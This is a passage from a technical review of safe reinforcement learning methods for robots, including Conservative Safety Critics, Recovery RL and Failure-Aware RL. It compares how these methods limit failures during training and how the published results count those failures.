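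CSC failed much less often during training than the other methods, with failure rates up to 50% lower than those of earlier safe-exploration methods, and its task reward was similar or better. CPO and the ensemble also eventually brought their failure rates close to zero, but CSC did so much earlier. This matters for a robot because most failures happen early in training.

The ensemble is the most informative comparison because it also has a safety critic. CPO and TRPO run whatever action the policy proposes, so CSC's advantage over them may come mainly from screening actions rather than from overestimating their risk. The baselines did not include SQRL. The "up to 50%" figure is the best case, and with four seeds the size of the gap in any one environment is uncertain.

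Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. However, there were still quite a few failures with χ = 0, a limitation that Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. Across the limits they tested, the average failure rate dropped below the specified limit after about 500 episodes. A robot failing at exactly a 3% limit would fail 15 times in that period, so a robot that starts well above the limit can have most of its failures before the critic becomes useful.

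In the car task, every method had fewer failures when its buffer was filled beforehand with 1,000 recorded steps, labelled by whether the car was inside a trap. CSC improved the most. The paper warns that, without further assumptions, CSC will not work on tasks that are hard to solve at all, such as those with an unstable robot, and suggests starting with easier versions of them.

### Putting the caution in the right place

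CSC raises its risk estimates for actions that are rare in the data, whether or not they are dangerous. MICE, the method of Gao and colleagues, raises its cost estimates near states known to be unsafe. It stores unsafe states from the previous round and adds an extra cost to each new state based on its similarity to the ten nearest stored states. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates the costs the agent incurs and falls when it overestimates them.

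The MICE paper reports far fewer constraint violations than the baselines, with similar reward, on eight simulated tasks with six seeds each. In the four tasks with a speed limit, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Replacing the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 reduced the reward in every case, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so adding caution everywhere is not enough. But MICE gives no warning about a danger unlike any the agent has met, which CSC's term might, and a robot that rarely falls would have little in its memory. MICE's worst-case bound subtracts the expected extra cost from CPO's bound and keeps the same trust-region term.

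Researchers disagree about which way to correct a safety critic's estimates. *Safety Modulation* (2025) penalises large values in the critic to keep it from overestimating future risk. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which concerns offline learning, raises the estimate by adding a multiple of the standard deviation of several critics to their average. It explains that errors matter more in a cost critic than in a reward critic because a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas the algorithm compares the cost critic's output with a limit, so its size matters too.

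That is also the objection to deliberate overestimation. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, argue that critics without a firm link to the real failure probability give inconsistent assessments or make robots needlessly cautious. A critic without a discount does not solve this, because over an unlimited time almost any robot will fail eventually and every state gets the same score. They use the fact that the probability of surviving t more steps from state s settles into a simple pattern:

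P(no failure for t steps) ≈ c · φ(s) · κᵗ

κ describes the policy as a whole, while φ(s) describes how safe a state is relative to others. For a robot with a 5% risk at every step, κ is 0.95 regardless of the discount a designer would have chosen. κ and φ are the dominant eigenvalue and eigenfunction of the operator that updates survival probabilities from one step to the next. Jang and colleagues learn both from recorded trajectories without a model of the robot. Their method matched recent baselines in reward and safety in simulation, and they used it to filter the actions of a real robot arm preparing food. Because φ is only relative, a designer still needs the constant c to turn it into a probability and compare it with a limit.

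### Learning from a single bit

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies why contrastive reinforcement learning systematically overrates risky actions. This method trains an agent to reach goals by learning which future states tend to follow an action. A failure ends the episode and removes the states that would have come later, but the method compares only the futures that remain and ignores how much is missing. The correction weights each example by the share of the future that survives. It improved both survival and success at reaching goals in navigation and walking tasks, using no signal beyond the failure bit. The corrected method still counts an episode that reaches its time limit without a failure as survived, even if the robot was about to fall, and this remains an open problem.

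Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, return to a fixed horizon, as in intrinsic fear. Their critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for a set number of steps, and it learns from labels taken directly from recorded runs. They combine several critics by averaging the most pessimistic estimates. When the predicted safety is too low, they use a formula to change the action as little as possible, instead of resampling it. They report fewer catastrophic failures under pushes, noisy actions and terrain changes, with competitive reward.

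A pessimistic estimate can support a stronger guarantee than CSC's if the robot already has a safe policy to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) lets the learner act only if the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost after the safe policy takes over, stays below the limit. Otherwise the safe policy acts. With high probability, every training episode then meets the limit, provided the learned model's error ranges are accurate and several other assumptions hold. The theorem multiplies the model's uncertainty by a factor that contains γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so an uncertain model would leave the safe policy in control most of the time.

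The quality of the fallback policy can matter as much as the critic's. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent explores with one policy and switches to a pre-trained safety policy when a critic detects danger. The agent made no mistakes in three training runs with one safety policy, and more than 25 with the worst. In a cart-pole balancing task, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, because the switch had come too late. In a typical failed episode, the critics in the ensemble disagreed sharply just before the failure, probably because the safety policy had had little training in those states.

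## Recovery RL: a second policy that takes over

Several of the methods above rely on a backup policy that someone has to supply. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one alongside the task policy. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward, and the recovery policy only to minimise the predicted probability of failure. A safety critic, which learns from the same equation as SQRL's, determines which policy controls the robot at each step.

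### Why one policy may do both jobs badly

SQRL and the Lagrangian methods train a single policy on reward minus a penalty for risk, and the two terms can conflict. In the first version of their paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a tight passage, where the reward encourages the agent to enter but the penalty discourages it.

Suppose getting through earns 10 units of reward, and an untrained agent hits the wall in 20% of attempts. If the weight on risk is 100, the expected penalty for an attempt is 20 units, so the agent learns to stay away. It then never gets the practice that might have lowered the risk to 1% and made attempts worthwhile. If the weight is 20, the penalty is only 4 units, and the agent practises but keeps hitting the wall. With two policies, the task policy can keep trying to enter while the recovery policy steers the agent away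 from the walls.

Some of the conflict remains. If the safety critic rates every way into the passage as too risky, the recovery policy turns the agent back each time, and the task policy gets no practice there either. The safety threshold now determines how the agent trades reward against risk.

### The safe set, the recovery set and the switch

A threshold ε on the critic's estimate, Q_risk(s, a), divides all pairs of states and actions into two sets:

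safe set = all pairs (s, a) with Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε

recovery set = all other pairs

At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the state-action pair is in the safe set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action, which the algorithm does not check against the threshold.

The sets contain state-action pairs, so a robot next to a wall is in the safe set if it proposes to move away and in the recovery set if it proposes to move toward it. Thananjeyan and colleagues mention a simpler critic that rates states alone, but with that critic the recovery policy could take over only once the robot was already in a dangerous state.

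SQRL also blocks actions whose estimated failure probability is above a threshold, but it looks for a replacement among further samples from the task policy. If that policy almost always drives forward, the samples will all be slight variations on driving forward, whereas a recovery policy can reverse. Unlike the reset policy in Leave No Trace, which has to return to the starting position, the recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state.

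The critic predicts failures for the two policies combined, since that is how the robot behaves. An action that brings the robot close to an obstacle can therefore count as safe if the recovery policy reliably steers away afterwards. Unlike SQRL, Recovery RL keeps updating its critic during the real task, along with both policies.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free one is a network trained to output the action with the lowest predicted risk. The model-based one uses a learned model to predict the next 5 to 15 states and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted risk. Both can choose unsafe actions if the critic underestimates the risk. To make this less likely, the algorithm trains two critics and uses the higher estimate.

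The method has no safety guarantee, and Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. They argue informally that if the switch stayed fixed after pre-training, the task policy would be learning in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the usual results would apply. But the switch changes as the critic and the recovery policy learn.

### Learning from staged failures

Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded examples of failure, which need not show anyone succeeding at the task. A person can stage these failures gently, for instance by tipping a glass over slowly, so that the robot does not have to learn by knocking it off a table.

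In the navigation tasks, a simple program placed the agent at random and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks with blocks, it guided the gripper towards a block and added random noise close to it, so blocks were likely to topple. The datasets had 6,000 to 20,000 steps. The share of steps with a violation ranged from about 2% in the block task (363 of 20,000) to 17% in a maze with camera images (3,466 of 20,000).

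For the real robot, the data included 649 steps with violations. An earlier dataset of 10,000 steps on the same machine took about three hours to collect. The experiments' failure counts exclude these staged failures, just as SQRL's counts exclude failures during pre-training.

### Which action the task policy learns from

When the recovery policy overrides a proposed action, the algorithm could record either the proposed action or the executed one for training the task policy, and the choice matters a great deal.

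Suppose the robot is at a wall, the goal is on the other side, and the robot receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal. The task policy can propose going straight on or going round, which takes 12 steps and so has a value of −12. The task policy's critic values going straight on at −5, because the goal would be five steps away if there were no wall. The safety critic puts "straight on" in the recovery set, so the recovery policy moves the robot one step back.

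If the algorithm records the executed action, the task policy learns that stepping back earned −1. The estimate for going straight on stays at −5, so going straight on still looks best. The robot walks up to the wall and proposes the same action again. This can continue indefinitely.

Recovery RL instead records the proposed action with what happened next, which Thananjeyan and colleagues call relabelling. In this record, going straight on earned −1 and left the robot one step further back. Returning to the wall takes another step, so each attempt wastes two steps. Without discounting, and if each new estimate fully replaces the old one, the value of going straight on drops from −5 to −7, −9, −11 and −13. After four attempts it is worse than −12, so the task policy goes round.

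On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe similar behaviour in a simulated maze. Early in training, the task policy keeps steering the agent towards the walls and the recovery policy keeps steering it away, so it moves back and forth. Later the agent reaches the goal with occasional help from the recovery policy, and by the end of training it rarely needs any.

The safety critic and the recovery policy train on the executed action. If the safety critic trained on relabelled data, it would learn that heading straight at a wall leads to a harmless step back, and the switch would soon let the robot walk into the wall. The algorithm therefore stores each step twice, once with the executed action and once relabelled. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, recommends as a general rule that the critic behind a shield learn from the executed action. This is right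 for Recovery RL's safety critic but not for its task critic.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both ways of recording an overridden action, along with two that also penalise the proposal. Relabelling doesn't require choosing a penalty, because the agent's only loss from an unsafe proposal is the lost time. But the task policy may keep proposing unsafe actions if the recovery policy happens to move the robot towards the goal, so the recovery policy, like a shield, has to stay in place after training.

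Relabelled records can also go out of date. If the safety critic later learns that a certain gap is wide enough to pass through safely, the stored data still show the agent being turned back there.

### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Three of the simulated tasks were navigation problems in which the agent knew its position and had to avoid obstacles or walls. A fourth was a maze that the agent saw only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block from among other blocks without tilting any of them by 15 degrees or more. One of these added a second arm that moved back and forth through the workspace. In every task, a violation ended the episode. Each method was run with ten random seeds.

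All the methods used SAC, the off-policy algorithm behind SQRL, to learn the task. They differed in how they limited failures:

| Method | How it limits failures | Shared pre-trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | hands control to the recovery policy | yes |
| SQRL | rejects risky actions and penalises predicted risk | yes |
| Lagrangian relaxation | penalises predicted risk with an adjusted multiplier | yes |
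| RSPO (risk-sensitive policy optimisation) | penalises predicted risk with a weight that falls to zero | yes |
| RCPO | subtracts weighted predicted risk from the reward | yes |
| Fixed penalty | subtracts a constant from the reward at a violation | no |
| Unconstrained | does nothing | no |

Four of the baselines had the same pre-trained critic, so the experiment mostly compares ways of using a critic's predictions rather than differences in access to examples of failure. In SQRL's original design, the policy also practised an easier version of the task first. Here SQRL received only the staged failures, so the experiment does not test the method as designed.

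Recovery RL had the best score in all six tasks. In the navigation tasks and the camera maze, both kinds of recovery policy beat every baseline. In the two block tasks, only the model-based one did, and the model-free one was much weaker. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that the model-based policy makes up for some of the critic's errors by planning several steps ahead. They report that the baselines, including SQRL, often completed the task about as many times as Recovery RL but with many more violations.

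In the task with stationary blocks, model-based Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations. But when the second arm was moving, another method succeeded more often, and in some tasks a baseline had fewer violations than Recovery RL but also fewer successes.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. An overhead camera provided images of the scene, and a neural network detected collisions from the motor currents and joint positions. Model-free Recovery RL did better than the unconstrained method and Lagrangian relaxation, with three runs of each. The test did not include SQRL, RCPO or the fixed penalty.

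### What the score hides

Thananjeyan and colleagues summarise each run by a single number:

score = (successes + 1)/(violations + 1)

Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times on the robot. These figures do not mean that Recovery RL had 2 to 20 times fewer failures. The ones added in the score prevent division by zero.

A cautious robot with 9 successes and no violations scores (9 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 10. A bold robot with 499 successes and 49 violations also scores (499 + 1)/(49 + 1) = 10, but an owner whose robot breaks at the first collision would much prefer the cautious one.

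The score is also very sensitive when violations are rare. A robot with 499 successes scores 500 if it has no violations and 250 if it has one. A difference of one violation can therefore produce a twofold gain, and a difference of 19 can produce a twentyfold gain. Recovery RL had almost no violations in the two simpler navigation tasks, so small differences in the count could have changed its score a lot.

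The first version of the paper reported 2- to 80-fold gains in simulation, using three seeds. It also reported a 12-fold gain on the surgical robot, but in a different task, where the instrument had to avoid an invisible forbidden zone. The later simulation figures are more reliable because they come from ten seeds, though some settings also changed. Both versions used three runs per method on the robot.

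The tuning may have favoured Recovery RL slightly. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the safety discount and threshold for their own method first, then used the same values for the baselines. SQRL's initial multiplier also came from the Lagrangian method. In the task with stationary blocks, the baselines used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, the values chosen for the weaker, model-free version of Recovery RL. The model-based version, which performed best, used 0.85 and 0.35.

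### What the results depend on

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on the task with stationary blocks, removing one part at a time. Without pre-training on staged failures, the method did much worse. Performance fell much less when they kept the pre-training but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task. Without relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded, as one would expect from the wall example.

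The default dataset for this task had 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results, and performance clearly dropped only with fewer. If the smaller set had the same share of violations, only about 18 of its steps contained a violation. This result is encouraging for real robots, but it comes from a single simulated task. A more varied environment may require many more examples to cover the different ways of failing.

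Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a higher safety discount gives earlier warning of obstacles, but one that is too high spreads the predicted risk so widely that safe and unsafe states look alike. They used values between 0.5 and 0.85. As in SQRL, values this low can allow a mistake that leads to failure several steps later.

The Recovery RL experiments also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The table gives the share of violations that happened under the recovery policy's control, and leaves out the two simpler navigation tasks.

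| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze with camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Blocks | 95% | 98% |
| Blocks with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

A high share means that the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or could not prevent the failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues see this as encouraging because the robot could call a person for help at such moments. On the surgical robot, however, every recorded violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had missed the danger and the robot would not have called for help.

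An independent test suggests how much the method needs its pre-training. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared several algorithms on two simulated driving tasks, without giving them any staged failures to learn from. In the simpler task, a car was rewarded for driving along a road but had to stay below a speed limit. Recovery RL broke the limit on about 187 steps per 500-step episode, compared with about 7 for a Lagrangian method. In the other task, driving in traffic, Recovery RL averaged 14 violations per episode to the Lagrangian method's 9, with a slightly higher success rate (78% against 74%). Zhang and colleagues think errors in the safety critic are the most likely cause of the violations.

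Unlike the original, their version also continued episodes after a violation, because the cars did not learn to drive otherwise. Its safety discount was 0.99, far above the values that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose. The result is therefore weak evidence against recovery policies in general, but it fits the poor performance without pre-training in the block task.

### Failure-Aware RL

Robots that handle objects now often learn first from human demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the recovery idea to this second stage to reduce failures that need a person to intervene, such as breaking an object or letting a ball roll out of reach.

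The method trains three components in advance. The task policy learns from demonstrations of successful attempts, and the recovery policy from demonstrations of getting out of near-failures. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, learns from demonstrations of both successes and failures. During practice on the real task, only the task policy continues to learn. Li and colleagues keep the recovery policy fixed because there are too few failures to train it on.

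The world model replaces Recovery RL's critic. It compresses the current observation into a short code z₀, predicts the codes for the next H steps, and estimates at each step whether a failure occurs:

predicted risk = Σᵢ γᵢ · c(zᵢ, aᵢ), for i from 0 to H, with γᵢ = γ_risk to the power i

The recovery policy acts if this sum exceeds a threshold. The sum keeps counting after the first failure, so it is a discounted count rather than a probability, and an object that stays out of bounds for three steps adds to it three times. The predicted actions a₁, a₂ and so on come from the task policy alone, so the sum forecasts what would happen if the recovery policy did not intervene, whereas Recovery RL's critic accounts for later interventions.

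The task policy learns from the executed recovery action, without relabelling. It trains with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which assumes that the actions in the data came from the current policy. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that recording the executed action may suit off-policy methods better for a similar reason. Li and colleagues still report good returns, probably because their task policy can already do much of the task and their recovery policy gives it sensible actions to copy. They also prove that replacing risky actions improves learning, but the proof assumes that safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones. This assumption may not hold in a task like the tight passage, where the risky route is the one that earns the reward.

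The simulated experiments used four tasks in which a robot arm had to push an object or knock a ball into a goal. Over a million steps of training, Failure-Aware RL had on average 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than Uni-O4, the same learning algorithm without protection. One variant replaced the world model's forecast with a critic like Recovery RL's, and another replaced the recovery policy with a planner that used the world model to search for safe actions. The table shows the number of episodes with a failure.

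| Task | Failure-Aware RL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object round a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The forecast helped most with the rolling ball. In the vase task, the results varied by about 700 between runs, so the differences there mean little. The test covers only the critic, not Recovery RL as a whole. Even the best version had hundreds or thousands of failures, far too many for most real robots.

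Li and colleagues then trained a real robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda, for 50 episodes on each of three tasks. The arm had to push an object treated as fragile around a wall, push an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path, and kick a ball towards a target on uneven turf. On average, the arm spent 73.1% fewer time steps in a failed condition than with Uni-O4. The system ran at about five steps per second, so an object that touched the wall for two seconds would add about ten to the count. A method could therefore lower the count by shortening contacts without preventing any of them.

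They also report that performance rose by 11.3%, which matches the method's average gain over its own starting policy. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 gained about 15%, although it started from a lower return in all three tasks and finished lower in two of them. The robot results therefore support the claim that the recovery policy reduced failures without an obvious loss of performance, but not the claim that it made the robot learn faster.

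An operator spent 30 to 60 minutes per task collecting the demonstrations. For part of that time, the operator deliberately steered the robot into failures, and the 73.1% figure does not account for those failures.

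## Training-time failures compared across the methods

The published results do not show which method causes the fewest failures during training, because the methods rest on different assumptions and failures were counted in different ways. The table lists each method's main guarantee and result. The results come from the original papers, except the Lagrangian result, which comes from Safety Gym.

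| Method | What the guarantee limits | Needed beforehand | When the guarantee holds | Measure of failure | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Expected cost after each update, plus an error term | A cost signal and a limit | If every update is exact; the error term is usually very large | Average cost per episode | Cost close to the limit in all five tasks |
| Lagrangian methods | Expected cost of the final policy | A cost signal and a limit | At convergence, under further conditions | Cost per step over all of training | About a quarter of unconstrained PPO's cost rate |
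| Shielding | Violations of a stated rule at any step | A model that includes everything the environment can do | From the first step, if the model is correct | Crashes | No crashes in a driving simulation |
| Early resets with Leave No Trace | Nothing | A reward for returning to the start | No guarantee | Hard resets | Half as many hard resets when pushing an object, a tenth as many near a cliff |
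| SQRL | Discounted failure probability of each policy on the real task | A setting where failures are tolerable | If the critic is exact and no action has a small risk of immediate failure, among other conditions | Failure rate on the real task | Robot fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as with SAC |
| Conservative Safety Critics | Failure probability after each update, plus error terms | The failure signal | With high probability, once the critic is accurate | Failures per episode and in total | Failure rates up to 50% lower than with earlier methods |
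| Recovery RL | Nothing | Recorded examples of failure | No guarantee | Ratio of successes to violations | 2 to 20 times the next best ratio in simulation |

Shielding has the strongest guarantee and needs the most prior knowledge. Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) needs only the failure signal to start, but its guarantee does not apply early in training, when most failures happen.

### How the choice of measure changes the winner

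Suppose three robots each train for 300,000 steps on the same task. Their episodes differ in length because each episode ends when the robot succeeds or fails.

| Robot | Episodes | Failures | Successes | Failures per episode | (Successes + 1)/(failures + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30 | 200 | 3% | 6.5 |
| B | 3,000 | 60 | 500 | 2% | 8.2 |
| C | 1,500 | 75 | 1,200 | 5% | 15.8 |

Robot A has the fewest failures, B has the lowest failure rate, and C has the best ratio of successes to failures. The SQRL paper mainly reports failure rates, the CSC paper plots failures per episode and in total, and the Recovery RL paper uses the ratio, so their measures could rank different robots first. If every failure means a repair, the total matters most, and A is the best choice despite having the lowest ratio.

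Safety Gym's cost rate, by contrast, counts unsafe steps instead of separate incidents. A robot that touches a wall once for 50 steps has the same cost as one that touches it 50 times for one step each. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* therefore proposes a measure of how long violations last. For each batch of episodes, it takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode's length. It then averages this share over the worst 10% of batches.

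In a small navigation task, CPO and WCSAC (a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes) both spent 11% of training steps in the unsafe area. But WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer in the last third of training, when the new measure was 0.50 for WCSAC and 0.20 for CPO.

The measure is biased against on-policy methods, which had 10 or 20 episodes per batch in these experiments, while off-policy methods had one. The worst of ten episodes tends to look worse than a single episode. CPO is on-policy, so the bias cannot explain its better result here. But in another task, the paper rates a Lagrangian version of SAC as safer than TRPO-Lagrangian, although the SAC version's cost rate was almost twice as high (33% against 17%). The difference in batch size may explain part of that rating.

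Cost per episode can also be misleading when episodes end early. In one of the paper's tasks, a one-legged robot should hop below a speed limit. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than another constrained method, but its episodes were much shorter. A robot that falls after 50 steps can have at most 50 unsafe steps, so frequent falls make its cost per episode look low.

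### Different tasks, starting points and experimenters

SQRL and CSC were both tested on a simulated four-legged robot, but from different starting points. The SQRL robot could already run at 0.3 metres per second when the main count of falls began, while the CSC robot could only stand. Their fall rates are therefore weak evidence of which method is safer. The number of seeds also varies, with three in Safety Gym, four for CSC and ten for Recovery RL in simulation.

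CPO and the critic methods also learn from different information. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that CPO assumes it can query a cost at every step. CPO can also run on a 0/1 failure signal, but because it is an on-policy method, it can make little use of recorded failures. The Recovery RL experiments, which gave every method with a safety critic the same recorded failures, did not include CPO.

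Most of these comparisons come from the winning method's developers, who know best how to tune it. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned their baselines for the ratio of successes to violations, so other settings might have given some baselines fewer violations but also fewer successes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did not test SQRL, which they describe as concurrent work. Srinivasan and colleagues used CPO as a baseline for SQRL but report no failure rate for it in the text.

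### Counting the failures in pre-training

The main results for SQRL and Recovery RL don't count the failures used to train the critic. Whether those failures were worthwhile depends on how long the robot then works on the real task.

Suppose a robot without a critic fails in 15% of episodes, and one with a pre-trained critic fails in 5%. The critic prevents 100 failures per 1,000 episodes. If pre-training caused 300 failures, and all failures are equally serious, the robot has to run for 3,000 episodes before the critic has prevented as many failures as pre-training caused.

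| Episodes on the real task | Total failures without a critic | Total failures with a critic, including pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 350 |
| 3,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 800 |

In general, the number of episodes needed is

N = w · F/(p₀ − p₁)

F is the number of failures in pre-training, p₀ is the failure rate without the critic, and p₁ is the failure rate with it. The weight w is how bad a pre-training failure is relative to one on the real task, so w = 1 means they are equally bad.

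This calculation assumes constant failure rates, but a robot without a critic also learns to fail less. If its rate drops from 15% to 5% after 2,000 episodes, matching the robot with the critic, the critic prevents only 200 failures in total, fewer than the 300 that occurred in pre-training.

In the running task, if the published fall rates refer to episodes, SQRL had roughly 100 fewer falls than SAC on the real task. Pre-training lasted as long as the real task, and SQRL would break even with SAC on total falls within the experiment only if it fell at most about 100 times in pre-training. An untrained robot could easily fall more often than that. In the cube task, pre-training lasted a million steps, twice the default for the real task.

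But this counts all the pre-training falls against SQRL, which is appropriate only if the alternative is a robot that starts directly on the real task. In the experiment, SAC went through the same pre-training without a safety critic, and Srinivasan and colleagues report that learning with the critic improved safety even in that phase. SQRL may therefore have no extra failures to make up for compared with a pre-trained SAC robot.

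Recovery RL's recorded failures may be easier to make up for. If each of the 363 violations in the stationary-block dataset was a separate failure and the critic prevented 100 failures per 1,000 episodes, the robot would need 3,630 episodes to make up for them. The smaller dataset, which had about 18 violations and also worked well, would need only about 180 episodes. A person can also stage failures gently, which lowers w.

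If pre-training takes place in simulation, w is practically zero and the critic can start preventing failures in the first real episode, provided it still works on the real robot. The table applies the formula to several hypothetical cases, all with a failure rate of 15% without a critic.

| Pre-training | Cost of pre-training, in real failures | Failure rate with the critic | Episodes needed to make up for it |
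|---|---|---|---|
| On the real robot, 300 ordinary failures | 300 | 5% | 3,000 |
| On the real robot, 300 gentle failures at a tenth of the cost | 30 | 5% | 300 |
| In simulation, and the critic works equally well on the robot | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| In simulation, followed by 30 real failures to correct the critic | 30 | 10% | 600 |
| In simulation, and the critic does not help on the robot | 0 | 15% | no saving |

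A critic trained in an inaccurate simulator could do harm, for example by rating a dangerous action as safe and blocking safer alternatives. The SQRL, CSC and Recovery RL papers do not test a simulator-trained critic on a real robot.

### Independent runs of the constrained methods

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, adds robots, tasks and algorithms. OmniSafe is a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. Shared tasks and code remove some of the differences described above, but researchers still have to count failures during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration* reviews four benchmark suites. Safety Gym and GUARD provide the cost rate over training, but Safety-Gymnasium and the fourth suite do not.

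The paper reports both kinds of figure for three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every method trained for 10 million steps with three seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. Its authors had not devised any of the methods in this table:

| Task | Method | Unsafe steps during training | Final cost per episode | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | CPO | 5% | 13 | 36 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 17% | 75 | 20 |
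| | SAC-Lagrangian | 33% | 182 | 58 |
| Point robot, goal | CPO | 1% | 43 | −0.4 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 27 | −1.6 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 6% | 57 | 26 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | CPO | 12% | 19 | 531 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 17% | 15 | 868 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 72% | 265 | 1,218 |

CPO had the lowest share of unsafe steps during training in all three tasks. This is the reverse of the Safety Gym result, where the Lagrangian methods had less than half of CPO's training cost rate. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the tasks and settings, and three seeds are too few to establish one.

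The goal task also shows why the return matters, because CPO was unsafe in only 1% of training steps but barely learned to reach goals. Its final policy exceeded the cost limit, although this result comes from just 10 test episodes per seed.

SAC-Lagrangian had the most unsafe steps in every task, even though it can reuse old failures and the other two methods cannot. Its multiplier started at zero and had a learning rate of 0.0003, compared with 0.005 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so the penalty may have risen too slowly.

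### Recovery RL against a Lagrangian method

In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested both Recovery RL and a Lagrangian method. They proposed the method that did best overall, but had no obvious stake in which of these two did better. They built all the methods on the off-policy algorithm TD3 and ran five seeds per task. The table gives the percentage of all training steps that were unsafe.

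| Task | TD3 without safety measures | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | Lagrangian with a multiplier for each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 20.0 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 42.2 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| Point robot among hazards | 12.8 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 4.3 |
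| Driving in traffic | 6.2 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The ordinary Lagrangian method had clearly fewer unsafe steps than Recovery RL in four tasks. In the other two tasks, ant and robot arm, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. A Lagrangian method that learns a separate multiplier for each state did better than Recovery RL in all six. Zhang and colleagues found that both Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. They recommend keeping it far below the policy's learning rate.

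On the pole-balancing task, testing only the finished policies would miss how often the methods failed during training. At the end of training, Recovery RL was unsafe in 0.10% of steps and the Lagrangian method in 0.03%. But over the 100,000 training steps, Recovery RL had about 16,600 unsafe steps and the Lagrangian method had about 9,050. Recovery RL's total was only about a sixth lower than that of TD3 without any safety measures.

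These results do not show that Recovery RL fails when used as intended. The paper describes no pre-training on staged failures, and Recovery RL also did much worse without it in its original experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a safety threshold of 0.1 in every task and say that it corresponds to looking at least 100 steps ahead. By their formula, this requires a safety discount of at least 0.977 (0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1), far above the values in Recovery RL's original experiments. The results also come from the same research group as the SafeRL-Kit driving tests described earlier, so they are not fully independent confirmation of those tests.

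Another of their experiments is relevant to whether the task policy should learn about risk at all. Their method trains the policy with a fixed penalty on predicted cost, then adjusts each proposed action in up to 20 small steps until its predicted cost is low enough. The ant was unsafe in 0.6% of training steps with both parts, 2.5% with only the penalty, and 13.3% with only the adjustment. The corresponding figures for the quadrotor were 5.4%, 8.7% and 18.2%.

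This supports combining a mask and a penalty, as SQRL does, over training the task policy on reward alone, as Recovery RL does. The evidence is only indirect, because a small adjustment to an action can do less than a recovery policy that takes over for several steps.

### CPO against learned safety filters

Oh and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing CPO with a pre-trained critic. In their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, a simulated car had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, or drive around a circle without hitting the walls. They tested two safety filters, each with a fallback policy and a safety estimate learned in advance. One filter used only the estimate to decide when the fallback policy should take over, much like Recovery RL's switch. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach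 a known safe state, such as a standstill.

The baselines were CPO, and SAC with an early reset after each violation. Oh and colleagues counted violations over 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task, with five seeds. The simulating filter had no violations. The filter that used the estimate had some, but fewer than either baseline. CPO had the most in the goal task, and SAC with early resets had the most in the circle task.

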